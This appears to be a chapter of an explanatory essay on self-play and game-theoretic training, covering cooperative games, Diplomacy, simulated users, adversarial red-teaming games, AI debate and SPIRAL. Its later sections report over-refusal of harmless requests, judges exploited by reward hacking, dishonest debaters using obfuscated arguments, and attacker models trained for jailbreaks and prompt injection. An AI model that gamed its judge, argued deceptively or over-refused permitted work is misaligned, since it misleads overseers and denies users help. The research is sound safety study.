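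The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them during training. This raised the score when different agents played together to 15.3, and barely changed the score when agents played with copies of themselves. Training the network to also predict whether its own cards were playable discouraged private codes too. With this change, different agents scored 17.7 together without other-play and 22.1 with it. Other-play removes only the codes that depend on telling colours apart, so one agent still used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

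Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent did badly with people even though it scored 21 points with agents from other random starts, which made it far more compatible than the 12 agents above. Scores between programs are a useful first test, but programs can share a convention that no human would guess. The better agent also used the extra prediction task, so other-play may not account for all of the improvement.

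### Cooks who get in each other's way

Hanabi is difficult even for people. Carroll and colleagues built a simpler test from the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The cooks share the reward for each soup, and the kitchens are so cramped that they must coordinate.

Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play, another in a small population of agents, and a third with a human model, a network that imitates recorded human players. They tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played with one agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

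In one kitchen, the agent trained by self-play used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Training with a human model had a smaller advantage over self-play when the partners were real people instead of a simulated human, probably because people learned to work around the inflexible self-play agents. The human model didn't adapt in this way, so agents trained with it couldn't learn to take advantage of people's flexibility.

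The human model may have helped because it behaved more randomly than a trained copy, giving the agent practice in a wider range of situations, rather than because it resembled a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) later reported better results than the human model gave, without using any human data, which makes variety a more plausible explanation than it first seemed.

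Fictitious co-play trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starts and keeps three frozen versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learns to do as well as possible with this pool, and it has to adapt to its partners because they can't adapt to it. The partners vary in their habits because they had different starts, and in skill because they come from different stages of training.

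In a study with 114 people, teams with the new agent served significantly more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population that trained together, or with a human model. Participants also preferred the new agent as a partner. Its training pool needed to include unskilled old versions of the partner agents, which stand in for people who are still learning. With a simulated human, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the pool contained just the finished agents. AlphaStar's league also kept old versions, but as opponents, to stop training from cycling through the same strategies.

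Both studies assume that everyone wants the same thing and that the developer knows what it is. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* acknowledges that its agents don't infer preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a human partner dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. The agent trained with fictitious co-play adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The partners in its training pool made the most profitable soup in many different ways, but none of them wanted a different soup. The paper recommends adding partners who do, even if their preferences lower the score.

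*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains on a deliberately varied set of conventions. In the ring kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score with an expert human partner. The test involved 25 people, and the margin was barely statistically significant.

### Diplomacy, where self-play found its own customs

Most human interactions mix cooperation and competition. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. The scores always add up to the same total, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army often needs another player's support to advance, and the support counts only if it exactly matches the army's order. Even in no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, players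 have to guess what others expect of them.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained by self-play without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an average score of 87 per cent over 26 games. It was still easy to exploit, as KataGo was, and an attacker trained against it won up to 90 per cent of games. But ordinary strong players didn't find the weakness, and an attacker had to look for it.

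In a seven-player game, ordinary opponents were enough. Bakhtin and colleagues had one copy of a program play against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally strong, the single copy would get a seventh of the points, or 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, an older program, plans with networks trained on human games.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
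| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each do well among copies of themselves and badly among copies of the other, as one would expect if they had settled on different equilibria. DORA is not simply weaker, because SearchBot also collapses when it plays among DORA agents. Agents from two runs of the same method did badly with each other too, so DORA had not found the one right way to play that humans had missed. Training that started from human games led to an equilibrium much closer to SearchBot's.

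Having more than two players doesn't always cause this. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play from scratch had already produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players need each other's help much less.

### A penalty for leaving human conventions

Starting from human play isn't enough if training then moves away from it. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to each player's payoff u:

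u(π, others) − λ KL(π, τ)

Here τ is a network that imitates humans, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Their algorithm, piKL, is a no-regret learner for this adjusted payoff. Its policy converges to the same closed form as in RLHF, with human play as the reference model and a move's average payoff in place of the score.

In the ten-lever game, suppose people choose the third lever 28 per cent of the time and each of the others 8 per cent. Plain self-play picks one of the nine better levers at random and earns 0.10 on average with a person. Imitating people earns 0.14, and always choosing the third lever earns 0.28, the best possible. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.3, a policy that plays with itself has only one equilibrium, in which it chooses the third lever 87 per cent of the time and earns 0.25 with a person. With λ = 0.1, all ten levers still have their own equilibrium, and which one the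 learner reaches depends on where it starts. Any KL penalty leaves a single equilibrium in the preference game, as Munos and colleagues showed for Nash-MD, but with a shared payoff the penalty has to be strong enough.

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.001, the program scored about 5 per cent higher than search without a penalty when playing against imitators of human players, and it predicted human moves better. With λ = 0.1, it predicted them as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA's favourite order matched the human's only 29 per cent of the time. For two-player zero-sum games, they prove that piKL's average policies come close to an equilibrium of the original game. For other games, they prove only a weaker guarantee, that each player's average policy stays within a certain distance of human play.

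A program can be a good partner for humans without playing like a human. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into self-play training in a follow-up paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their program, Diplodocus, models the players as a mix of types, some with a strong penalty and some with a weak one, but chooses its own moves with a weak penalty. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the others without copying their mistakes.

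Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program.

| Program | How it trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker penalty for some player types | 26% ± 4 |
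| BRBot | best response to a network that imitates humans | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 |

The margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, which scored below an equal share. Their lead over BRBot is within the margin of error, so the tournament alone doesn't show that self-play adds much to a good response to human behaviour. Games against a pool of other programs give stronger evidence, because Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent in them and BRBot scored 18. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to work with.

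The full game of Diplomacy adds negotiation in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) presents Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers what the other players intend from their messages and writes messages that support its own plans. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average, though this may be due to its strategy rather than its negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and humans and analysed the messages separately from the moves. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but had limited ability to persuade them.

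### When language itself drifts

Language is also a convention. Words are interchangeable labels, like the levers, so two copies of a program can agree on any meaning for them. Bakhtin and colleagues remark that a program trained from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, describe two early studies. In 2017 Kottur and colleagues found that agents that learned to communicate through self-play invented codes that people couldn't interpret. In the same year Lewis and colleagues started with a network that had learned English from human negotiations. Self-play could still make its language drift from English, so they alternated self-play with further training on human dialogues.

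Liao and colleagues returned to Lewis's negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, with a much more capable language model, GPT-3.5. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the full set is worth at most 10 points to either player. They exchange messages, and then each secretly submits a list of the items they want. If the lists are compatible, each player scores the value of the items they get. Otherwise, both score zero.

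A single number turns this into a family of games. If X is the value of player 1's items and Y the value of player 2's, player 1's reward is

X + λY

and player 2's is Y + λX. This λ weights the partner's score and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Suppose a deal gives player 1 items worth 7 and player 2 items worth 5:

| λ | Version | Reward for player 1 | Reward for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
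| 1 | cooperative | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | semi-competitive | 7 | 5 |
| −1 | strictly competitive | 2 | −2 |

Only the last version is zero-sum, so the simple theory would predict that self-play works best there and that it produces private codes in the cooperative version.

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the model then trained to imitate the dialogues with above-average rewards. Training ran for up to ten rounds and used no human examples. Sixty paid workers then played a total of 1,175 games with the models and earned a bonus for every point.

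| | Cooperative, with a copy | Cooperative, with people | Semi-competitive, with a copy | Semi-competitive, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Highest score after training | 12.1 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Agreement before | 6.8% | 32.7% | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| Agreement after ten rounds | 91.0% | 64.0% | 96.4% | 76.5% |

The cooperative scores count both players' items, so they aren't comparable with the semi-competitive ones, but in both versions most of the improvement carried over to games with people. In the strictly competitive version, the models learned to reach agreements with their copies but routinely failed to reach any with people in preliminary tests. They also did not improve against GPT-4, which they played in 100 games after each round.

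### Why cooperation worked and competition failed

Before training, GPT-3.5 made formal errors, such as submitting an invalid list, in 56 per cent of cooperative games, and 22 per cent ended early because it made five in a row. It also made up items and contradicted its own offers. After training, it made errors in less than 1 per cent of games, and the share of inconsistent messages fell from 24 to 4 per cent. These gains carried over because knowing the rules helps with any partner.

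In semi-competitive games with people, the models' scores rose with the number of training rounds, but the correlation vanished once Liao and colleagues left out games without a deal. The scores rose because the models closed more deals, not because they bargained better. The models could also have learned most of this without self-play. Training on a few hundred successful games by GPT-4 raised the cooperative score with people from 4.7 to 11.0, and further self-play raised it to 11.7 before it fell again.

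The cooperative models did show signs of fitting too closely to their copies. After ten rounds, they reached agreement in 91 per cent of games with a copy and 64 per cent of games with a person. Human mistakes explain part of the gap, but some of those mistakes came from people not reading the models' long messages to the end. Cooperative dialogues had grown longer during training, since a copy reads everything and benefits from every detail. The deals made with people were also worse. In 59 per cent of them, neither player could have got more without the other getting less, compared with 98 per cent of deals with a copy. The score with people had started to fall before the tenth round.

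Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for a private code to develop, and that a language model trained on text by many people may already resemble a varied population of partners. Either explanation would fit the Diplomacy results, where the starting point determined which conventions self-play reached. GPT-3.5 started out using English, and nothing in the ten rounds pushed it to change.

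The failure of the strictly competitive version doesn't contradict the minimax theorem. Either player can guarantee a reward of zero by submitting a list that can't fit the other's, so zero is the value of the game, and always refusing to agree is an equilibrium policy. That policy never loses but also never gains anything. Any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other an equally large negative one, so a sensible opponent would prefer no deal. The training method also wasn't a no-regret learner, and it kept games with zero-reward agreements to have enough examples. The models thus learned to agree with a copy of themselves, which the game doesn't reward.

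### Simulated users

Developers now train and test assistants in conversations with simulated users, which are usually other language models prompted to play a customer or a programmer. When an assistant model plays the user, the training is close to self-play even if the two models are different, because the simulated user writes like an assistant.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) explains that language models make unusually cooperative and orderly users because they have been trained to be perfect assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured the consequences in customer service. Simulated customers often opened with a full name, email address, order number and order date, whereas a real customer would typically write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Simulated customers also put up with the assistant's mistakes and rarely got angry.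 The assistant therefore succeeded more often on the same tasks with most simulators than with real people, for whom its success rate was 63.6 per cent. With some simulators, the rate reached 77.8 per cent.

This repeats the mistake in the cooperative game with 8 points, where the program planned for a perfect partner. Training only with such users gives an assistant little incentive to learn to ask for a missing order number. However, the customer-service figures come from testing, so they don't show how much worse an assistant becomes when it is trained this way.

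Two remedies resemble those from Overcooked. One is to imitate people more closely. *Flipping the Dialogue* trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of conversations, and its requests were more indirect and closer to real users' requests than GPT-4o's were. The other is to add variety. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) clustered the behaviour of real and simulated users and compared how often each cluster appeared. It found that 24 simulators differed greatly from real users in coding and writing tasks, but that a combination of two with complementary habits came closer than either alone. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), work on training assistants still mostly relies on role-playing models, despite progress on realistic simulators.

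### Assistance games

Even with better simulated users, the assistant still doesn't know what the user wants. In most of the cooperative games above, both players know the goal. In an assistance game, the user and the assistant share a payoff, but only the user knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to infer this from what the user does.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that sharing the user's payoff removes an incentive to deceive that RLHF can create. An assistant trained for approval can gain by making a bad result look good, but one that shares the user's payoff gains nothing from this, provided that training represents that payoff correctly. The paper's assistant, trained to help people build houses in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. The approach still needs an accurate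 model of how users behave, so it has the same problem as training with simulated users.

An assistance game can also have several equilibria, some better than others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) cites earlier proofs that finding the best equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even when the players' interests coincide. It avoids this problem for games in which the players mainly have to communicate. In those games, the best equilibrium is also the one a player would choose if they could commit to a policy first, and learning can reach it if one player changes more slowly than the other. A person with settled habits and an assistant that adapts to them would meet this condition, but two copies of a model that learn at the same speed would not.

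*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of assistance games that a robot can solve after a single human action. Several goals may call for the same efficient first step, so a robot that assumes the human is simply doing the task can't tell which goal the human has. If the human instead picks an action that reveals the goal, and the robot expects this, it can choose the right actions from the next step on. The paper tests this on a simple block-building task. The method works only if the human chooses actions to inform the robot and the robot interprets them that way, so it again depends on a shared convention.

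## Which alignment problems really are contests between two sides?

Some people try to get dangerous instructions out of a language model or make it leak private data. The developer wants the model to resist, so their interests conflict much as those of two poker players do. Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own model before others can. If a second model writes the attacks, the two models can train against each other in a game that represents a real conflict rather than just a comparison of two answers.

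### When the defender is safe against every request

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a request, the defender responds, and a judge scores the response. In the paper's theorem, an unsafe response scores −1, a refusal 0, and a safe and useful answer up to 1. The defender's goal is a high score and the attacker's is a low one, so the game is zero-sum.

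The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every request. If it responded unsafely to one, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's score to −1. Since an attacker at equilibrium can't gain by switching, the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

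The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, because it counts a response as safe whenever the judge does not score it −1. It also assumes that every request has a safe response, which is true if refusing is always safe, and that the attacker can send any request. If the attacker never finds a certain kind of request during training, the defender may respond to it unsafely, just as KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks after nine rounds of training against an adversary.

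The proof also has a gap, because it treats the defender's response to each request as fixed, while a language model draws its responses at random. In a game with two requests, suppose one is harmful, and no response to it scores better than a refusal. The other is borderline, and a good answer to it scores 1. If the attacker always sends the harmful request and the defender always refuses it, the defender scores 0 and can't do better. Now suppose the defender would give the borderline request an excellent answer half the time and an unsafe one half the time, for an average score of 0. The attacker gains nothing by sending it, so the two policies are an equilibrium even though half the defender's responses to the borderline request would be unsafe.

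### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

In the same game, the defender could refuse both requests and still earn 0 against an attacker who always sends the harmful one. The attacker would still gain nothing by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the payoff gives no reason to prefer a helpful defender to one that refuses everything.

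Real training can come close to this. Liu and colleagues tested a rival safety method, LLM-LAT, which made Llama-3.1-8B almost completely harmless. But on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

The game that Self-RedTeam actually trains on has a different payoff. The attacker receives a harmful or a harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. It earns points if the defender responds harmfully, but also if the defender refuses a harmless request. If both parts of the payoff have a weight of 1, the defender's scores are:

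| | Refuses | Answers safely | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. A correct response earns the defender 2 on either kind of request, so the value of the game is 2. An equilibrium defender has to respond correctly every time, because otherwise the attacker would send the requests that the defender sometimes gets wrong. With an exact judge and an unrestricted attacker, this payoff rules out both a defender that refuses everything and one that is unsafe half the time.

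The full training reward isn't quite zero-sum, because the attacker earns extra points for preserving the intent of the original request and both roles earn points for following the required format. Liu and colleagues interpret these terms as soft versions of rules about what each player may do. Under that interpretation, the theorem applies exactly only in the limit where the penalties for breaking the rules become infinite.

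### Why a reward for helpfulness ends the zero-sum game

These scores depend on whether the defender answers a harmless request, but not on how good the answer is. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the game alone, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. They therefore also trained it, outside the game, to imitate the original model's answers. This brought the win rate back to 38.1 per cent, but attacks from the WildJailbreak collection then succeeded 37 per cent of the time instead of 27.

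To make the game account for answer quality, a developer has to reward the defender more for better answers and decide how this affects the attacker's payoff. If the attacker's payoff stays the same, the two payoffs no longer add up to a constant, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply. If the attacker loses whatever the defender gains, the game stays zero-sum, but the attacker is then rewarded for getting any bad answer, including gibberish.

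Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, consider the game too easy for the attacker if it can win by confusing the defender. Such an attacker has little reason to look for requests that elicit real harm. This is an objection to how the models train, not to the game's solution, because at an exact equilibrium the defender would resist the confusing requests too.

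Their method, AdvGame, gives up the zero-sum payoff. When the request is harmful, the defender should deflect, which means offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker wants it to comply. When the request is harmless, the defender should comply, and the attacker wants it to deflect. Neither side wants gibberish. In simplified scores, the payoffs for a harmful request are:

| Response | Defender | Attacker in a constant-sum game | Attacker in AdvGame |
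|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

AdvGame also trains the attacker and defender as separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. Safety training can also interfere with the attacker's role. The standard Llama model refuses to write attacks at all, so for their Llama experiments they started the attacker from a version without safety training.

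AdvGame's judge compares pairs instead of scoring one response at a time. For the defender, it compares two responses to the same request. For the attacker, it compares two rewritten requests together with the responses they received, and a rewrite that loses the original request's intent can't beat one that keeps it.

Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a single equilibrium if each model has a KL penalty and every probability can change freely. The proof is easy because the defender sees the request before it responds. Its best response to a request doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so neither side has to be unpredictable, as players do in rock-paper-scissors. In theory, the defender could learn from a list of all possible requests. The attacker's job is to find the ones that matter, so it is more a way to fill gaps in the training requests than an opponent in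 the classical sense.

This breaks down when the wording of a request doesn't reveal the intent behind it. If a student and a criminal ask the same question, the best response depends on how often each asks it, and the defender, like a poker player, must act on incomplete information. The proof avoids this problem by letting the best response depend on the original request and its category, neither of which a deployed model can see.

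### How well the two approaches work

Paulus and colleagues compared the methods on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used Liu and colleagues' published version of the Qwen model but trained the Llama version themselves. All figures are percentages.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
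| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Adaptive attacks in readable language (PAIR) | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Adaptive attacks with unreadable text (GCG) | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
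| Helpfulness score on Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame is much safer against attacks in ordinary language and does better on Arena-Hard. It has no clear advantage against unreadable attacks, which its attacker never learns to write. AdvGame's Llama model also fails to answer three in ten harmless requests that look harmful, so changing the payoff hasn't removed the tendency to refuse. On another set of harmless requests, its compliance rose slightly, from 84.4 to 88.0 per cent.

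Liu and colleagues report more favourable results for Self-RedTeam on Llama. Their model still answered 93.6 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 72.8 per cent for Paulus and colleagues' retrained version. Their model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent. The two teams used different judges and training runs.

Liu and colleagues' results also show that training is still far from what the theorem describes. The defender's responses to its own attacker became harmless nearly 100 per cent of the time, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against the finished models in 21 to 54 per cent of cases, so the attacker had evidently not searched all requests. Self-play did help, though. With the same imitation training, Qwen2.5-14B gave in to 37.2 per cent of these attacks after self-play, compared with 50.5 per cent after training on a fixed set of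 requests.

It is tempting to credit AdvGame's lead to the non-zero-sum payoff, but the two methods differ in many other ways, including the size of the judge. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time, using Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
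| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Latest models write the training samples | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The change in the last row makes the largest difference. In the full method, each model's samples come from a running average of its parameters, which smooths out sudden changes much as the anchor in Nash Prox does. Training the attacker matters less than either this averaging or the pairwise judge. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam keeps the separate models and the new payoff, but uses single scores and a learning algorithm similar to Self-RedTeam's. Its figures are 14.9 and 22.3 per cent, compared with 16.8 and 41.1 for Self-RedTeam. These experiments don't separate the effect of the payoff from that of using two models.

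OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) later trained an attacker on a far larger scale, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The attacker mostly tries prompt injection, planting instructions in web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads while doing a task. The defender is rewarded for resisting and for finishing the original task, so the rewards are typically asymmetric, as in AdvGame. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses, as the exploiters do in AlphaStar's league.

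OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a test based on a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4 per cent of the time. On harder attacks and scenarios that the developers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attempts. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

### Debate turns checking an answer into a contest

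Red-teaming starts from an existing conflict, while debate creates one to help people judge answers they can't check alone. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, so the game is zero-sum by design. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Suppose that a long computation would settle a question, and that some of its steps are human judgements. Debater A claims that the computation would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time. The debate goes through it in order:

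1. A states the probability that the next step gives a 1 and not a 0.
2. Both debaters contribute a random number, and the combination decides the result of the step, so neither can control it.
3. B can accept this or stop the debate and dispute A's probability.
4. If B disputes it, the judge repeats only that step many times and rules on whether A's figure was close enough.
5. If B never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

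If the claim is true, A can win at least two thirds of the time against any opponent by stating the true probabilities. Disputes then nearly always fail, and without a dispute the computation ends in "yes" as often as it really would. If the claim is false, true probabilities would usually lead to "no", so A has to misstate some of them to win, and B can wait for a clear misstatement to dispute.

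The judge must be able to settle any single step, but never has to follow the whole computation. For a step that consists of a human judgement, the protocol averages 192 d² log 100 independent judgements, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how strongly errors in individual judgements can shift the final result. With K = 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million judgements. This worst-case figure doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is far more than anyone would collect.

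The theorem treats people's average judgement as the truth, so if they consistently misjudge some kind of step, honest play means agreeing with their mistake. Holland and colleagues add that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the debate conveys to the judge.

### Arguments too large to check

The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can find the step where the other side cheated. A dishonest debater may give an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find with a feasible amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires a game in which both debaters answer honestly at equilibrium, and notes that in classic debate an obfuscated argument lets the dishonest side force a draw.

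If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, a critic who can't tell which one may reasonably consider each step 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, and will lose a dispute about almost any of them. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a game to address this problem. A prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each a probability instead of having to point to a flaw. The honest prover can win if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscated arguments, and needs about as much computation as the prover.

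But the game also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false claims backed by obfuscated arguments. It would reject the 1,000-step proof even if every step were correct. Training should push a prover towards stable arguments where they exist, but the theorem doesn't establish how many important questions have them.

### Debaters trained by self-play

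Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics. One copy, Alice, solves a problem, and another, Bob, criticises the solution. A smaller judge model, which doesn't change during training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The judge could solve only about 67 per cent of the problems on its own.

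Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Her reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level for many more steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

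These results depend on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The game was still constant-sum, but its payoff no longer tracked the truth. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes kept Bob from explaining a point properly. Kenton and colleagues think models trained with debate will probably exploit the judge by default. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

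A weak AI judge may also be a poor substitute for a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters defended opposite statements for three rounds and could not concede. People used the debates to correct their judgements, but weaker models didn't. Experiments with weak AI judges may therefore underestimate how much debate would help people.

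Prover-verifier games train the judge too. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained some provers to convince it with correct solutions and others to convince it with wrong ones. The training was meant to make solutions easier to check, and it did make them more legible. But the verifier learned from problems with known answers, so the method still needs an exact payoff during training.

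### SPIRAL keeps the real games

One way to get an exact payoff is to go back to games with rules. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, the toy game Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The program that runs each game determines the winner, so no judge has to assess the play. The negotiation game has a winner, unlike the cooperative deals in Liao and colleagues' experiments.

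SPIRAL uses these games to improve reasoning on other tasks. After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Average before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
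| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which haven't learned to follow instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already been trained further and gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the large gains may therefore come from learning to write out their reasoning and finish with a usable answer, which ordinary post-training also teaches. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model to 43.4 per cent, so most of its improvement didn't require a variety of games.

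Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values. In later training, the models worked through cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions.

The choice of opponent also mattered. A model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit a fixed opponent. The self-play model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against a slightly older copy of itself. They interpret this as a sign that the opponent stayed challenging, but an even score between near-copies doesn't measure progress.

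Using one network for both opponents also caused problems. The player who moves first in noughts and crosses wins more often, even without playing better. SPIRAL therefore subtracts the average result for each role in each game before updating the network. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their benchmark scores fell.

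SPIRAL comes closer to the classical conditions than any of the language-model games above, because its rules are fixed and its payoff is exact. But the payoff contains no information about how people want an assistant to behave. The benchmarks measure whether a model can solve problems, and the skills it learns can be used for good or bad. Liu and colleagues tested transfer on games including Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. Training on three other games raised a model's win rate in Truth and Deception from 49.6 to 84.0 per cent.

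## What happens when the model also writes the tasks?

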